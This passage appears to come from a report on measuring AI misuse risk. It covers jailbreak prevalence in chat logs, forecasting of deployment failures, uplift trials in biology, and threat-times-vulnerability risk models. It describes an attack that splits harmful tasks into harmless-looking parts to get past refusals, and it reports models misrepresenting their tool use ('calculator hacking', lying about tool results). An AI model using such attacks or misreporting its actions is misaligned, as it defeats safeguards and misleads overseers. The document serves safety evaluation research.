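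Conversation logs don't depend on people's memory. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combines six public datasets containing 2.2 million conversations in total. Nearly 90% of the conversations came from LMSYS and WildChat, in which the general public talked to a range of models. OASST2 also came from the general public, and ShareGPT was a site where people posted their wildest ChatGPT conversations. The other two datasets came from red-teaming events at the DEF CON hacker conference.

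Software scored each side of a conversation for toxicity, meaning abusive or otherwise offensive language. If only the user's side was toxic, the conversation counted as a failed jailbreak, and if both sides were, it counted as a successful one. About 5% of the conversations contained an attempt, and about a third of the attempts succeeded. This definition is crude because it doesn't consider what users intended. A polite request for help with a weapon would count as a normal conversation, while an exchange in which a user swore at the chatbot and got an insult back would count as a successful jailbreak.

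The change over time is more informative than the totals. The toxicity of users' messages stayed about the same from month to month, but the toxicity of the chatbot's replies dropped in June 2023 and mostly stayed lower. Creo and colleagues attribute the drop to updates of the models behind the chatbot. People seem to have kept asking for much the same things, so prevalence fell because of a lower success rate rather than fewer attempts.

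This trend comes from WildChat alone, because the other datasets had no dates or covered too short a time. WildChat's users had agreed to have their conversations published, which probably kept some of the worst requests out. Monthly averages could also hide a short burst of attempts after somebody published a new attack.

Creo and colleagues also measured how complex the attempts were, using features such as vocabulary and sentence structure. Toxic conversations were hardly more complex than normal ones, even in the groups that set out to break models. The researchers conclude that human ingenuity limits what ordinary users attempt, which would help a developer that focuses on the attacks it sees in its logs. They warn that this could easily change, because specialists could develop more sophisticated attacks that laypeople then copy.

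### What OpenAI found in ChatGPT's traffic

A company that runs a chatbot can measure failures in its own traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to test OpenAI's pre-release forecasts. To make these forecasts, OpenAI has a new model rewrite the last reply in real conversations. An AI grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in both the rewritten replies and the replies users received after the release.

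For nine of these categories OpenAI also had scores from tests with difficult prompts. The results for GPT-5.4 were as follows:

| Type of failure | Failure rate on difficult prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
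| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 |

A team that set its priorities by the difficult prompts would have worked on graphic violence well before sexual content, although sexual content was eight times as common in real use. It might also have thought it had solved extremism and non-violent wrongdoing, because the difficult prompts produced no failures in either.

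The difficult prompts were not much better at showing whether a problem was growing. Across three successive releases, 13 of the failure rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The difficult prompts correctly indicated the direction of seven of these changes, about as many as random guessing would. Three of the six misses concerned extremism, where the difficult prompts produced no failures in any release. The simulated conversations correctly indicated the direction of 12 of the 13 changes.

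This partly answers the complaint that prevalence can be measured only after failures have happened to real people. With a good forecast, a company could act before release. But the forecasts of the actual rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they were closer to the truth than an assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but were no better overall. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, which engineers may be able to fix.

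They also found that failure rates often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Users may have changed what they asked, or OpenAI may have adjusted its instructions to the model. Either way, a lower count in one month is weak evidence that a model has become safer.

### Whether public conversations can stand in for private ones

Outside researchers cannot see ChatGPT's logs, so they would need a substitute. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether WildChat could serve as one. They randomly sampled about 100,000 of its conversations, had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to each, and used an AI judge to grade the replies in 19 categories. They compared the results with OpenAI's estimates of how often the same models failed in real use.

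For the three newest models, the rates estimated from WildChat were wrong by a factor of about three on average. Across all five models, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The estimates are imprecise, but the real rates spanned four orders of magnitude, so the estimates were usually good enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one. The match is surprising because the WildChat conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and people have since found many other uses for chatbots.

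WildChat was less useful for comparing models. In the related experiment by Williams and colleagues, it correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher failure rate 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did worst on six categories connected with agents, such as lying about a software tool's results. Sheahan and Carroll report that the errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools.

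The sample size also limits which failures are likely to appear. A failure has to occur about three times per 100,000 replies to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of this size. Self-harm failures in GPT-5.4 are just above that rate, at 3.7 per 100,000.

Sheahan and Carroll also gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked an AI judge whether each reply showed any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to look for high-stakes misbehaviour such as deception. The two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This might mean that a model's everyday faults are related to its rarer and more serious ones. But Petri's overall scores might instead depend mostly on everyday faults, in which case the agreement is little evidence about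 serious ones. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right, so it is unclear whether counting common failures can give warning of rare ones.

### People in distress

When users are in distress, the developer mainly needs to know how many of them get a bad reply. The argument that attackers will keep trying until something works is weak in this case.

Multiplying the number of users in distress by the failure rate in tests gives a reliable estimate of failures in real use only if the test rate holds there. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts these shares into 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week, based on 800 million weekly users. In tests of more than 1,000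 difficult conversations each, 91% of the updated model's replies on self-harm and suicide met OpenAI's standards, as did 92% on psychosis, mania and other mental health problems. If the remaining 9% and 8% applied to everyone in these groups, about 108,000 people with signs of suicidal planning or intent and 45,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania would get a reply that fell short of those standards each week.

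Those products are not usable estimates. They could be too high, because most real conversations on these subjects are presumably easier than the deliberately hard ones in the tests. They could also be too low, because the test figure is a failure rate per reply and many of these people receive more than one reply. So 108,000 is not a reliable upper limit.

It is also unclear how serious a "bad reply" is. OpenAI counts any reply that does not fully meet its standards, and some of these may do no harm. Mental health experts who graded replies for the company agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

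More recent figures make it possible to skip the multiplication. In March 2026 GPT-5.4 gave 3.7 replies per 100,000 that failed on self-harm, and 5.2 that encouraged delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, as Williams and colleagues found. These are counts from real conversations, so they need no assumption about how difficult the conversations were. The rates sound tiny, but a model that answered 3 billion messages a day, about as many as ChatGPT's users were sending in August 2025, would fail on self-harm about 110,000 times a day. (The real number is uncertain, because ChatGPT uses several models and because even a very accurate grader can distort such a low rate. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 100,000 would account for more than a quarter of the 3.7.)

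Combining these counts with the older estimates gives implausible failure rates. OpenAI found signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages, or 50 per 100,000. With 3.7 failures per 100,000 messages, this suggests that GPT-5.4 failed in about 7% of such cases. That is more than five times its 1.3% failure rate on self-harm prompts that OpenAI chose to be difficult. The same calculation for psychosis and mania gives a failure rate of 52%. The results are probably implausible because the figures come from different months and models and use different definitions. For example, a reply can encourage a paranoid belief in somebody who shows no sign of a mental health emergency.

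Neither the shares of users in distress nor the failure counts can yet show a trend. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million in February, but did not update the shares in distress. In July, OpenAI forecast that disallowed replies on mental health would fall from 0.03% of conversation turns with GPT-5.5 to 0.02% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Even the lower figure is about four times the rate that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4. OpenAI had changed its methods since the spring, so the difference does not show that ChatGPT became worse. Facebook and YouTube could report a fall over several years because they kept measuring roughly the same thing.

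### What the logs leave out

A count of real failures covers only the conversations that the company examines. Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT's temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from software that programmers had connected to the model. They also excluded everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. Some of these exclusions protect people's privacy, but someone planning a crime has good reason to use a temporary chat or refuse permission, so the sample may contain too few of the users whose attempts matter most.

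The grader can also miss a failure in a conversation that it examines. Harassment is usually recognisable from the text alone, but whether an answer about chemistry or computer security is a failure can depend on who asked and why, because a student or an engineer may need the same answer as an attacker. If an attacker disguises the purpose of a request well enough to deceive the model, the disguise may deceive the grader too. The measured prevalence is then too low, and the error is likely to be largest for the most skilful attackers.

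Other attackers leave the service for an open-weight model such as Beam, which they can download and run where no company keeps a log. If a hosted chatbot becomes harder to misuse, some people will probably switch to one of these models. The company running the chatbot would see fewer attempts and failures, but it could not tell from its own data whether those people had given up or moved elsewhere.

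The most serious objection to counting failures in real use is that it can miss the few people who might cause a catastrophe. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%, and the company would need to examine 30 million conversations to raise that to 95%. A company may learn about some dangerous users by investigating suspicious accounts, but it cannot calculate a rate from those cases because they are not a random sample.

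Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for the imbalance. The company could then find rare failures by checking far fewer conversations, but only if it can guess where to look. Williams and colleagues also point out that the method would not help with dangers from a new model's new abilities. Nobody can have misused an ability that earlier models lacked, so old conversations may contain no sign of the problem.

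### Where a count works best

Proponents reply that these objections have much less force against common harms, for which there is no other direct measure. People who are distressed, lonely or angry mostly do not disguise what they are saying, and there are enough of them to appear in a sample. At GPT-5.4's rate, a random sample of 100,000 replies would contain about 63 cases of harassment, enough to estimate the true rate to within about 25%. Testing a model with difficult prompts can reveal that it is capable of encouraging a delusion and is a good way to check whether a particular fix works, but it cannot measure how many people had a delusion encouraged in a given week.

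A company that takes this approach should publish the number of failures as well as the rate. The number of weekly ChatGPT users grew by about 70% between August 2025 and November 2026. If each person used it as much as before, the failure rate would have had to fall by 42% to keep the number of bad replies the same. A company that published only the rate could report steady progress while more people received bad replies each week.

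A company that counts failures in real use would also need to account for their severity. GPT-5.4 produced about 30 times as many disallowed sexual replies as self-harm failures, but few people would want OpenAI to spend 30 times as much effort on them. Facebook's comparison with an emergency room suggests a reasonable compromise, which is to use prevalence to measure the size of each problem and judge its urgency separately. That judgment depends on how much damage a typical failure does, which a count of bad replies doesn't measure.

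## The case for counting only added harm

People who take the uplift view think a bad answer matters only to the extent that it gives someone more help than search engines, weaker AI models and other existing tools already offer. If a chatbot tells someone how to pick a lock, it may break its developer's rules, but they would treat that failure as close to harmless because library books and online videos contain the same instructions. A developer who agreed would first fix whichever failure adds most to what dangerous people can do, even if another jailbreak works more reliably or another failure appears more often in the logs.

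Counting only added harm would spare legitimate users some pointless refusals. Blocking an answer that anyone can find elsewhere annoys students and engineers without stopping an attacker. But this approach requires evidence about the harm rate, which is much harder to get than a test score or a count from the logs.

### Comparing a strong model with a weak one

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define uplift as a subtraction. They imagine an attacker with access to two models. The strong model refuses harmful requests, while the weak one answers them but is much less capable. The misuse rate r is the share of harmful tasks in a set T that the attacker completes correctly. Misuse uplift is then:

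Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

Here r_attack is the misuse rate when the attacker uses a jailbreak or another trick on the strong model, and r_weak is the rate when the attacker simply asks the weak one.

Suppose a jailbroken strong model completes 90% of an easy set of tasks and a weak model completes 85%. The uplift is only 5 percentage points, even though the 90% success rate looks alarming. On a harder set, the figures might be 45% and 5%, which would halve the strong model's success rate but raise the uplift to 40 percentage points, eight times as large.

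Brown and colleagues argue that most safety tests resemble the easy set. Most of the models they tried, including relatively weak ones, scored above 80% on the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. A jailbreak of a leading model could therefore add little harm on these requests, however often it worked.

The researchers therefore built a harder test. They had a model write 4,800 candidate questions, then kept those that several strong models answered the same way, safety-trained models refused and weak models usually got wrong. Only 50 biology questions remained. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly, mostly because it refused. When the attacker split each task into harmless-looking parts, the figure rose to about 51%. The weak model alone did little better than random guessing.

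This shows that a strong model can add a great deal, but not how much it adds to a typical harmful project. The researchers chose questions that weak models got wrong, which keeps r_weak low and makes a large difference likely. The formula also combines two of the report's frequencies. A low r_attack might mean that the jailbreak seldom works, or that it works but the answers are wrong, and a developer would respond differently to each.

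### Partial answers in long tasks

A dangerous project usually raises many questions, so one forbidden answer may be of little use. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue that non-experts gain significantly only if a model gives them accurate and detailed answers to the vast majority of their questions. Non-experts also need the model to be reliable, because they typically can't check scientific claims themselves.

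The researchers, who work at Claude's developer, Anthropic, used this reasoning to judge a set of classifiers. They invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten harmful questions, with rewards of up to $15,000. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had obtained all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Some participants did extract harmful information. An ordinary ASR would count each of those answers as a success, but they would probably not have enabled a novice to complete a whole project.

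Suppose that a novice has a 95% chance of completing a step with full help, 50% with partial help and 5% with little or none. If an attack yields full help on 60% of steps and partial help on the other 40%, the average chance per step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77. The chance of completing 50 steps is then about one in 470,000 (0.77⁵⁰), compared with 7.7% (0.95⁵⁰) with full help on every step.

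Partial answers on 40% of the steps therefore make success about 36,000 times less likely. But that figure depends heavily on assuming that the steps are independent and that the novice gets one try at each. The table shows the results under other assumptions, with the same 60/40 mixture of full and partial help.

| Assumption | Chance of finishing with full help | Chance with the 60/40 mixture | Reduction |
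|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, one try at each | 7.7% | 0.0002% | 36,000-fold |
| Independent steps, one retry after a failure | 88% | 0.47% | 190-fold |
| 60% of attackers get full help on every step, the rest get partial help on every step | 7.7% | 4.6% | 1.7-fold |

The second row is more realistic for any work in which people can see that a step has failed and repeat it. The third row describes a universal jailbreak that 60% of attackers have found. The average answer is no better than in the first row, but the safeguards now prevent fewer than half of the successes because all the good answers go to the same people. This supports the researchers' decision to concentrate on universal jailbreaks. It also means that the average quality score of leaked answers is a poor measure of harm unless the testers report how the good answers were spread across attackers.

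A single gap in the help an attacker gets can matter too. If the attacker gets full help on 49 steps and almost none on the last, the chance of finishing falls from 7.7% to 0.4%. That reduction disappears if a textbook or another model can fill the gap.

### Whether a jailbreak spoils the answer

Some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse by forcing it to work in a contorted way. Earlier researchers, including Nikolić and colleagues in 2025, called this loss of ability the jailbreak tax. If the tax were large enough, many apparently successful jailbreaks would be useless to the attacker, and a developer could reasonably assume a low harm rate.

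In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the tax still applies to more capable models. They collected 28 jailbreaks from outside testers, the British and American government AI institutes, and academic papers, and applied each one to Claude models answering multiple-choice questions from five scientific benchmarks, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of presenting the questions and kept the best score, because a real attacker would also look for the best way to use the jailbreak.

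The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy (20.4 percentage points). Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, lost 7.7% (7.1 points) when it could think for as long as possible. Stronger models lost less partly because they were better at understanding requests that a jailbreak had disguised. Across all the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on the benchmark that depended most on reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that depended most on remembering facts.

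The most effective attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. On the three models that Anthropic had protected with classifiers, the attack also got between 92% and 100% of a small set of harmful biology requests past the classifiers. An attacker using it would have had nearly the full ability of the model.

Comparing against weaker models matters just as much for measuring uplift. Even after an average jailbreak, Opus 4.6 outscored an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five benchmarks. An attacker could therefore gain more from a strong model degraded by a jailbreak than from a weaker model without one.

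Multiple-choice questions may understate the loss in longer work. If a 7.7% loss applied independently to each of 50 steps, the chance of completing them all would fall by a factor of 55. In a preliminary experiment with a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training, Zhu and colleagues found that a subset of the jailbreaks caused an average loss of 40% on an agentic task. But the loss varies too much between attacks for a developer to rely on it, and the researchers recommend that safety cases for leading models not depend on it.

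### Trials of planning and problem-solving

A model's benchmark score does not measure whether a person could use its answers. Researchers can test this by comparing people who have access to AI with people who have only the internet. They often call these experiments "uplift studies", though *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word does not specify the design, the quantity measured or the direction of the effect.

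Participants in the early experiments mostly wrote plans on paper. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes an OpenAI test of 100 participants in which GPT-4 produced at most a mild improvement in accuracy that was not statistically significant. RAND, a US research institute, also found no significant difference between the biological attack plans that red teams made with and without AI.

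Amazon later ran a much broader planning study of one of its own models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The researchers recruited people with limited technical education, gave them a fictional attacker's background and asked them to plan an attack with at least 100 casualties. One group used a search engine and another used the model. A third group planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second, which let the researchers distinguish help with writing a plan from help with improving one.

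Experts then graded each plan's accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success without knowing which group had produced it. The researchers confirmed material uplift, meaning a statistically significant improvement of meaningful size, only for radiological weapons. Yet the graders rated some model-assisted plans equivalent to an expert's instructions. A model can evidently help produce expert-quality instructions without measurably improving a group's plans overall.

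*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect on problems that people could solve at a computer. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI from one question to the next. The other 47 had scientific and programming backgrounds, and each worked either with AI or without it, typically on a single coding task. Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest tasks, and those working with AI could use several leading models from 2025.

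The researchers report that participants with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer rather than its probability. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly three-and-a-half-fold increase, which is still a large effect. Novices with AI did better than experts using only the internet on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

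The advantage did not appear on a long virology task, where participants with AI scored 0.534 and those without it scored 0.582, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both groups had received a key scientific paper, so much of the searching that AI might have helped with was already done. The uplift therefore depended on the resources the control group had as well as on what the model could do.

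### The laboratory trial

The best evidence about physical work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of the time. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five laboratory tasks related to building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them protocols or technical instruction.

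Participants did not have to get past safety classifiers, because the models ran without them. This makes the trial unusually relevant to the harm rate, because it comes close to measuring what a novice can do after a jailbreak has worked.

The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

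The AI group's results were more favourable on the individual tasks. Its success rate at growing cells was 68.8%, compared with 55.3% for the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. It did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate and final steps the researchers tracked.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, which under the model has a 95% probability of containing the true value, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, but the trial does not establish it.

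The sample was too small because the work proved harder than almost anyone expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People who cite the trial as proof that AI gives novices no help in a laboratory are overstating its results.

### The models or the users?

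The result may have been weak because the models gave poor advice, novices used them badly or written advice cannot replace practice. Hong and colleagues found signs of all three. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, presumably because some techniques are easier to copy from a video. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their work. But participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have helped.

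In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, went back to the conversations and laboratory notebooks from the DNA assembly task. This was the only task in which the AI group had a lower final success rate. Participants had to choose suitable components before doing the physical work, and a model should have been able to help with that choice.

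In the original analysis, 56 participants in the AI group appeared to have requested the right components, but many had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that only 29 made a final attempt with components and a method that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 but only 21% of the 56. Lack of practical skill was therefore a smaller obstacle than it had seemed, at least for this task.

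They attribute many of the wrong choices to bad advice and report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The older models also gave worse answers to poorly written questions, so both the models and their users contributed to the bad advice. But the 41% figure may be too high for novices in general, because people who chose the right components may also have been better at laboratory work. Only a new trial can show how much novices would benefit from better advice.

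Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in computer-based tasks, where models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. Some participants may have rejected correct advice or not asked for the help they needed. Outside a trial, people have months to learn, and other programmers can build tools that make a model easier to use. In reflections published by METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, one of the laboratory trial's authors suggests that, for these reasons, trials might underestimate what AI can do in real life.

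Researchers also disagree about how much protection inexperience provides. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. If so, failure in a demanding laboratory workflow is less reassuring than it looks. Otherwise, the large gains that Zhang and colleagues measured on computer tasks may rarely lead to physical harm. Turner's *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) is mainly about this gap between what evaluations measure and real-world risk.

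### Uplift in real misuse

Trials use volunteers, who may behave differently from criminals or spies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In its section on cyberattacks, it defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it. It considers speed, scale and depth, where depth seems to mean how far into a target an attacker can get and how much expertise they can apply.

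One case shows a gain in scale. A single French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and got into the systems of at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist stole an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data and built a search engine for exposing people linked to a political movement. Anthropic judges that such campaigns would previously have required a team.

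Speed is clearer in extortion cases that the company links to the criminal group ShinyHunters. In one, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

Other operations produced a great deal of forbidden output but little apparent harm. A French advertising company used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites. Most of the articles that Anthropic identified attracted little visible response from real readers. This operation would rank near the top by number of failures, but probably well below the activist's by added harm.

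A weapons project is harder to judge before it has produced a weapon. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude's safeguards blocked many requests, but not all. The group tested a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that did not depend on Claude, so it could keep some of the benefit.

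Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. They therefore cannot be used to calculate a harm rate, which would require knowing how many other successful attempts caused no harm. There is also no control group. The attacks used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched systems, and nobody knows how many of the 14 organisations the activist would have reached without AI. The cases are good evidence that AI has helped people do real damage, but how much it helped is Anthropic's estimate.

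### Grading the harm

Counting only added harm also requires a way to compare small harms with large ones. An expected-harm score does this by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its severity and adding the results. An ordinary ASR divides outcomes only into success and failure, so it can count a harmful result as a failure because it fell short of the attacker's full goal.

Suppose that a company tests an AI agent that handles email. Hostile messages try to make it send the attacker a complete customer list, an outcome to which the company assigns 100 points of harm. Sending a few customers' details earns 10 points. The company tries two defences against 100 attacks each:

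| | Full list sent | A few details sent | ASR | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 0 | 20 | 0% | 200 points |
| Defence B | 1 | 0 | 1% | 100 points |

Defence A has a perfect ASR, yet it allows twice as much harm as Defence B. Partial failures matter especially for agents, because an agent can do damage before it stops. It might delete one file out of a hundred, or reveal a password while declining to use it.

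The score's reliability depends on how severity points are assigned. If sending a few details earned 4 points instead of 10, Defence A would come out ahead, with 80 points. A company should therefore set the points before it sees the results and publish the raw counts as well. It also needs to subtract what the attacker could have obtained anyway, because a severe outcome might have happened without the model.

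### When the baseline moves

Uplift depends on what attackers could use instead, which changes over time. As freely available models improve, r_weak rises and the measured uplift of a jailbroken leading model can fall, even though attackers as a group are becoming more capable. A developer could therefore conclude, when the total danger is greatest, that its safeguards no longer matter.

If one of five companies with equally capable models leaves its model unguarded, each of the others can truthfully say that a jailbreak of its own model adds no harm. If they all remove their safeguards for that reason, together they give attackers far more help than a search engine could. Yet each company would count its own added harm as zero, because it treats the others' decisions as fixed.

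Attackers move between models. Anthropic found a platform serving virologists in regions where the company does not offer Claude. The platform sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. In another case, a researcher planning risky work on bird flu could get help only from two of Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers blocked the work on stronger ones. Anthropic estimated that the uplift was limited and mostly clerical. The classifiers seem to have helped in that case because the available substitutes were much worse.

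One remedy is to report uplift against two baselines. Comparing a model with the best available alternative shows what one company's safeguards can achieve now, and comparing it with tools that existed before modern AI shows how far the overall danger has grown. The second comparison is becoming harder to make because few people now use the internet without AI. Zhang and colleagues had to tell their control group to avoid the AI summaries in search results, and Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the network.

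Trials also become outdated quickly. According to METR, four new leading models came out during the laboratory trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year. METR's author proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster benchmark tests run in between. That could work if the developer can strengthen the model's safeguards after a worrying result, but not if people have already downloaded it.

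### Who measures the uplift

Developers often measure the uplift of their own models, and they have an obvious interest in finding little. Amazon employees led the study of Amazon's model, and Anthropic chose and interpreted the cases in its misuse report. This does not make the results wrong. Zhu and colleagues, all at Anthropic, reached an inconvenient conclusion about jailbreaks of the company's models. Gupta and colleagues used graders who did not know which group each plan came from, and they argue that developers should set the threshold for material uplift in advance. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's novice trials contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

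Outside researchers can help, though some are more independent than others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, partly funded the laboratory trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups, and the researchers published their plan for the main analysis before they knew who had used AI.

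The choice of statistical test can matter as much as who runs the trial. If a developer must act only when a trial finds a statistically significant increase, it will usually not have to act after a small trial. Requiring evidence that uplift is below a stated limit would be safer. The laboratory trial suggests that mid-2025 models probably did not multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task by more than about 2.6. Whether that is low enough depends on how many people would try, which no uplift trial can measure.

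## The case for estimating all three and multiplying

A company that releases a model has to make some assumption about how many people will try to misuse it, how often they will get past the safeguards and how much the answers will help them. If the company looks only at a red team's results, it is still making assumptions about the other two questions, but nobody can check them. People who favour multiplying all three frequencies think even rough estimates are better than unstated guesses.

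Proponents of estimating all three rates argue mainly that written estimates make disagreements easier to resolve. Two reviewers who disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release may find, after writing down their numbers, that they agree about the safeguards but differ a hundredfold on how many people will try to get past them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives this as a reason for publishing very uncertain figures, since experts cannot pinpoint their disagreement as precisely when an assessment contains only words.

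### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Engineers used this approach for floods long before anyone applied it to AI. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) suggests that it may have first been used to forecast floods on the Thames in the nineteenth century. Analysts today estimate how often a river will reach a given flow, how likely the levees are to fail when it does, and how much damage the water would then cause.

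US officials use the same structure for terrorism. FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the federal disaster agency, gives a widely used version:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

The Department of Homeland Security's risk lexicon (DHS, 2010) defines the threat of a deliberate attack as the likelihood that an adversary attempts it, which depends on both intent and capability. Vulnerability is the likelihood that the attack succeeds if attempted. These first two terms of the formula correspond closely to the attempt rate and the success rate. The formula has no separate harm rate, probably because a successful attack on a building does its damage at once. A chatbot that gives a forbidden answer has not yet hurt anyone, so the AI version needs an extra term.

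*Estimating Terrorism Risk* (Willis, Morral et al., 2005), a RAND study, recommended that DHS consistently define terrorism risk as expected annual consequences. A common unit lets officials compare frequent minor attacks with rare disasters.

A drawback of multiplying is that a single zero makes the whole product zero. Whitfield, Buehring and Bassett report in *GRiP* that DHS security advisers raised this concern in 2010 because they did not think it right to assign zero risk. A chatbot company would have the same problem if it found no attempts at some attack in its logs and entered zero for the attempt rate. Entering an upper limit would be safer. Even if the company could recognise every attempt, five years without one would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6 a year, at 95% confidence.

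### Loss events in information security

Computer security specialists have a more detailed version. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, an industry standard, starts with threat event frequency, the number of times an attacker is likely to act against a target in a given period. Multiplying this by vulnerability, the probability that such an act causes a loss, gives the loss event frequency. A hacker who attacks a web server and fails has caused a threat event but not a loss event. The analyst then estimates the size of each loss in money.

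The standard states a unit for every factor, which guards against the mismatched rates described earlier. Analysts can also split a factor that is hard to estimate. The Open Group divides threat event frequency into how often a potential attacker comes into contact with the target and how likely the attacker is to act after contact. The likelihood of acting depends on what the attacker hopes to gain, how much effort the attack seems to need and how likely the attacker is to be caught. Analysts can use this split to check an estimate for a chatbot. If they predict 20 serious attempts a year on a service with 1.2 billion weekly users, they are assuming that about one user in 60 million will make one.

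The Open Group also criticises analysts who look only at the worst case, because they consider what is possible and ignore how probable it is. This criticism applies directly to people who would act on any working jailbreak. But the standard is equally critical of software that reports risk more precisely than the inputs allow, and people who multiply estimates are especially prone to this mistake.

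### What the safety case has to show

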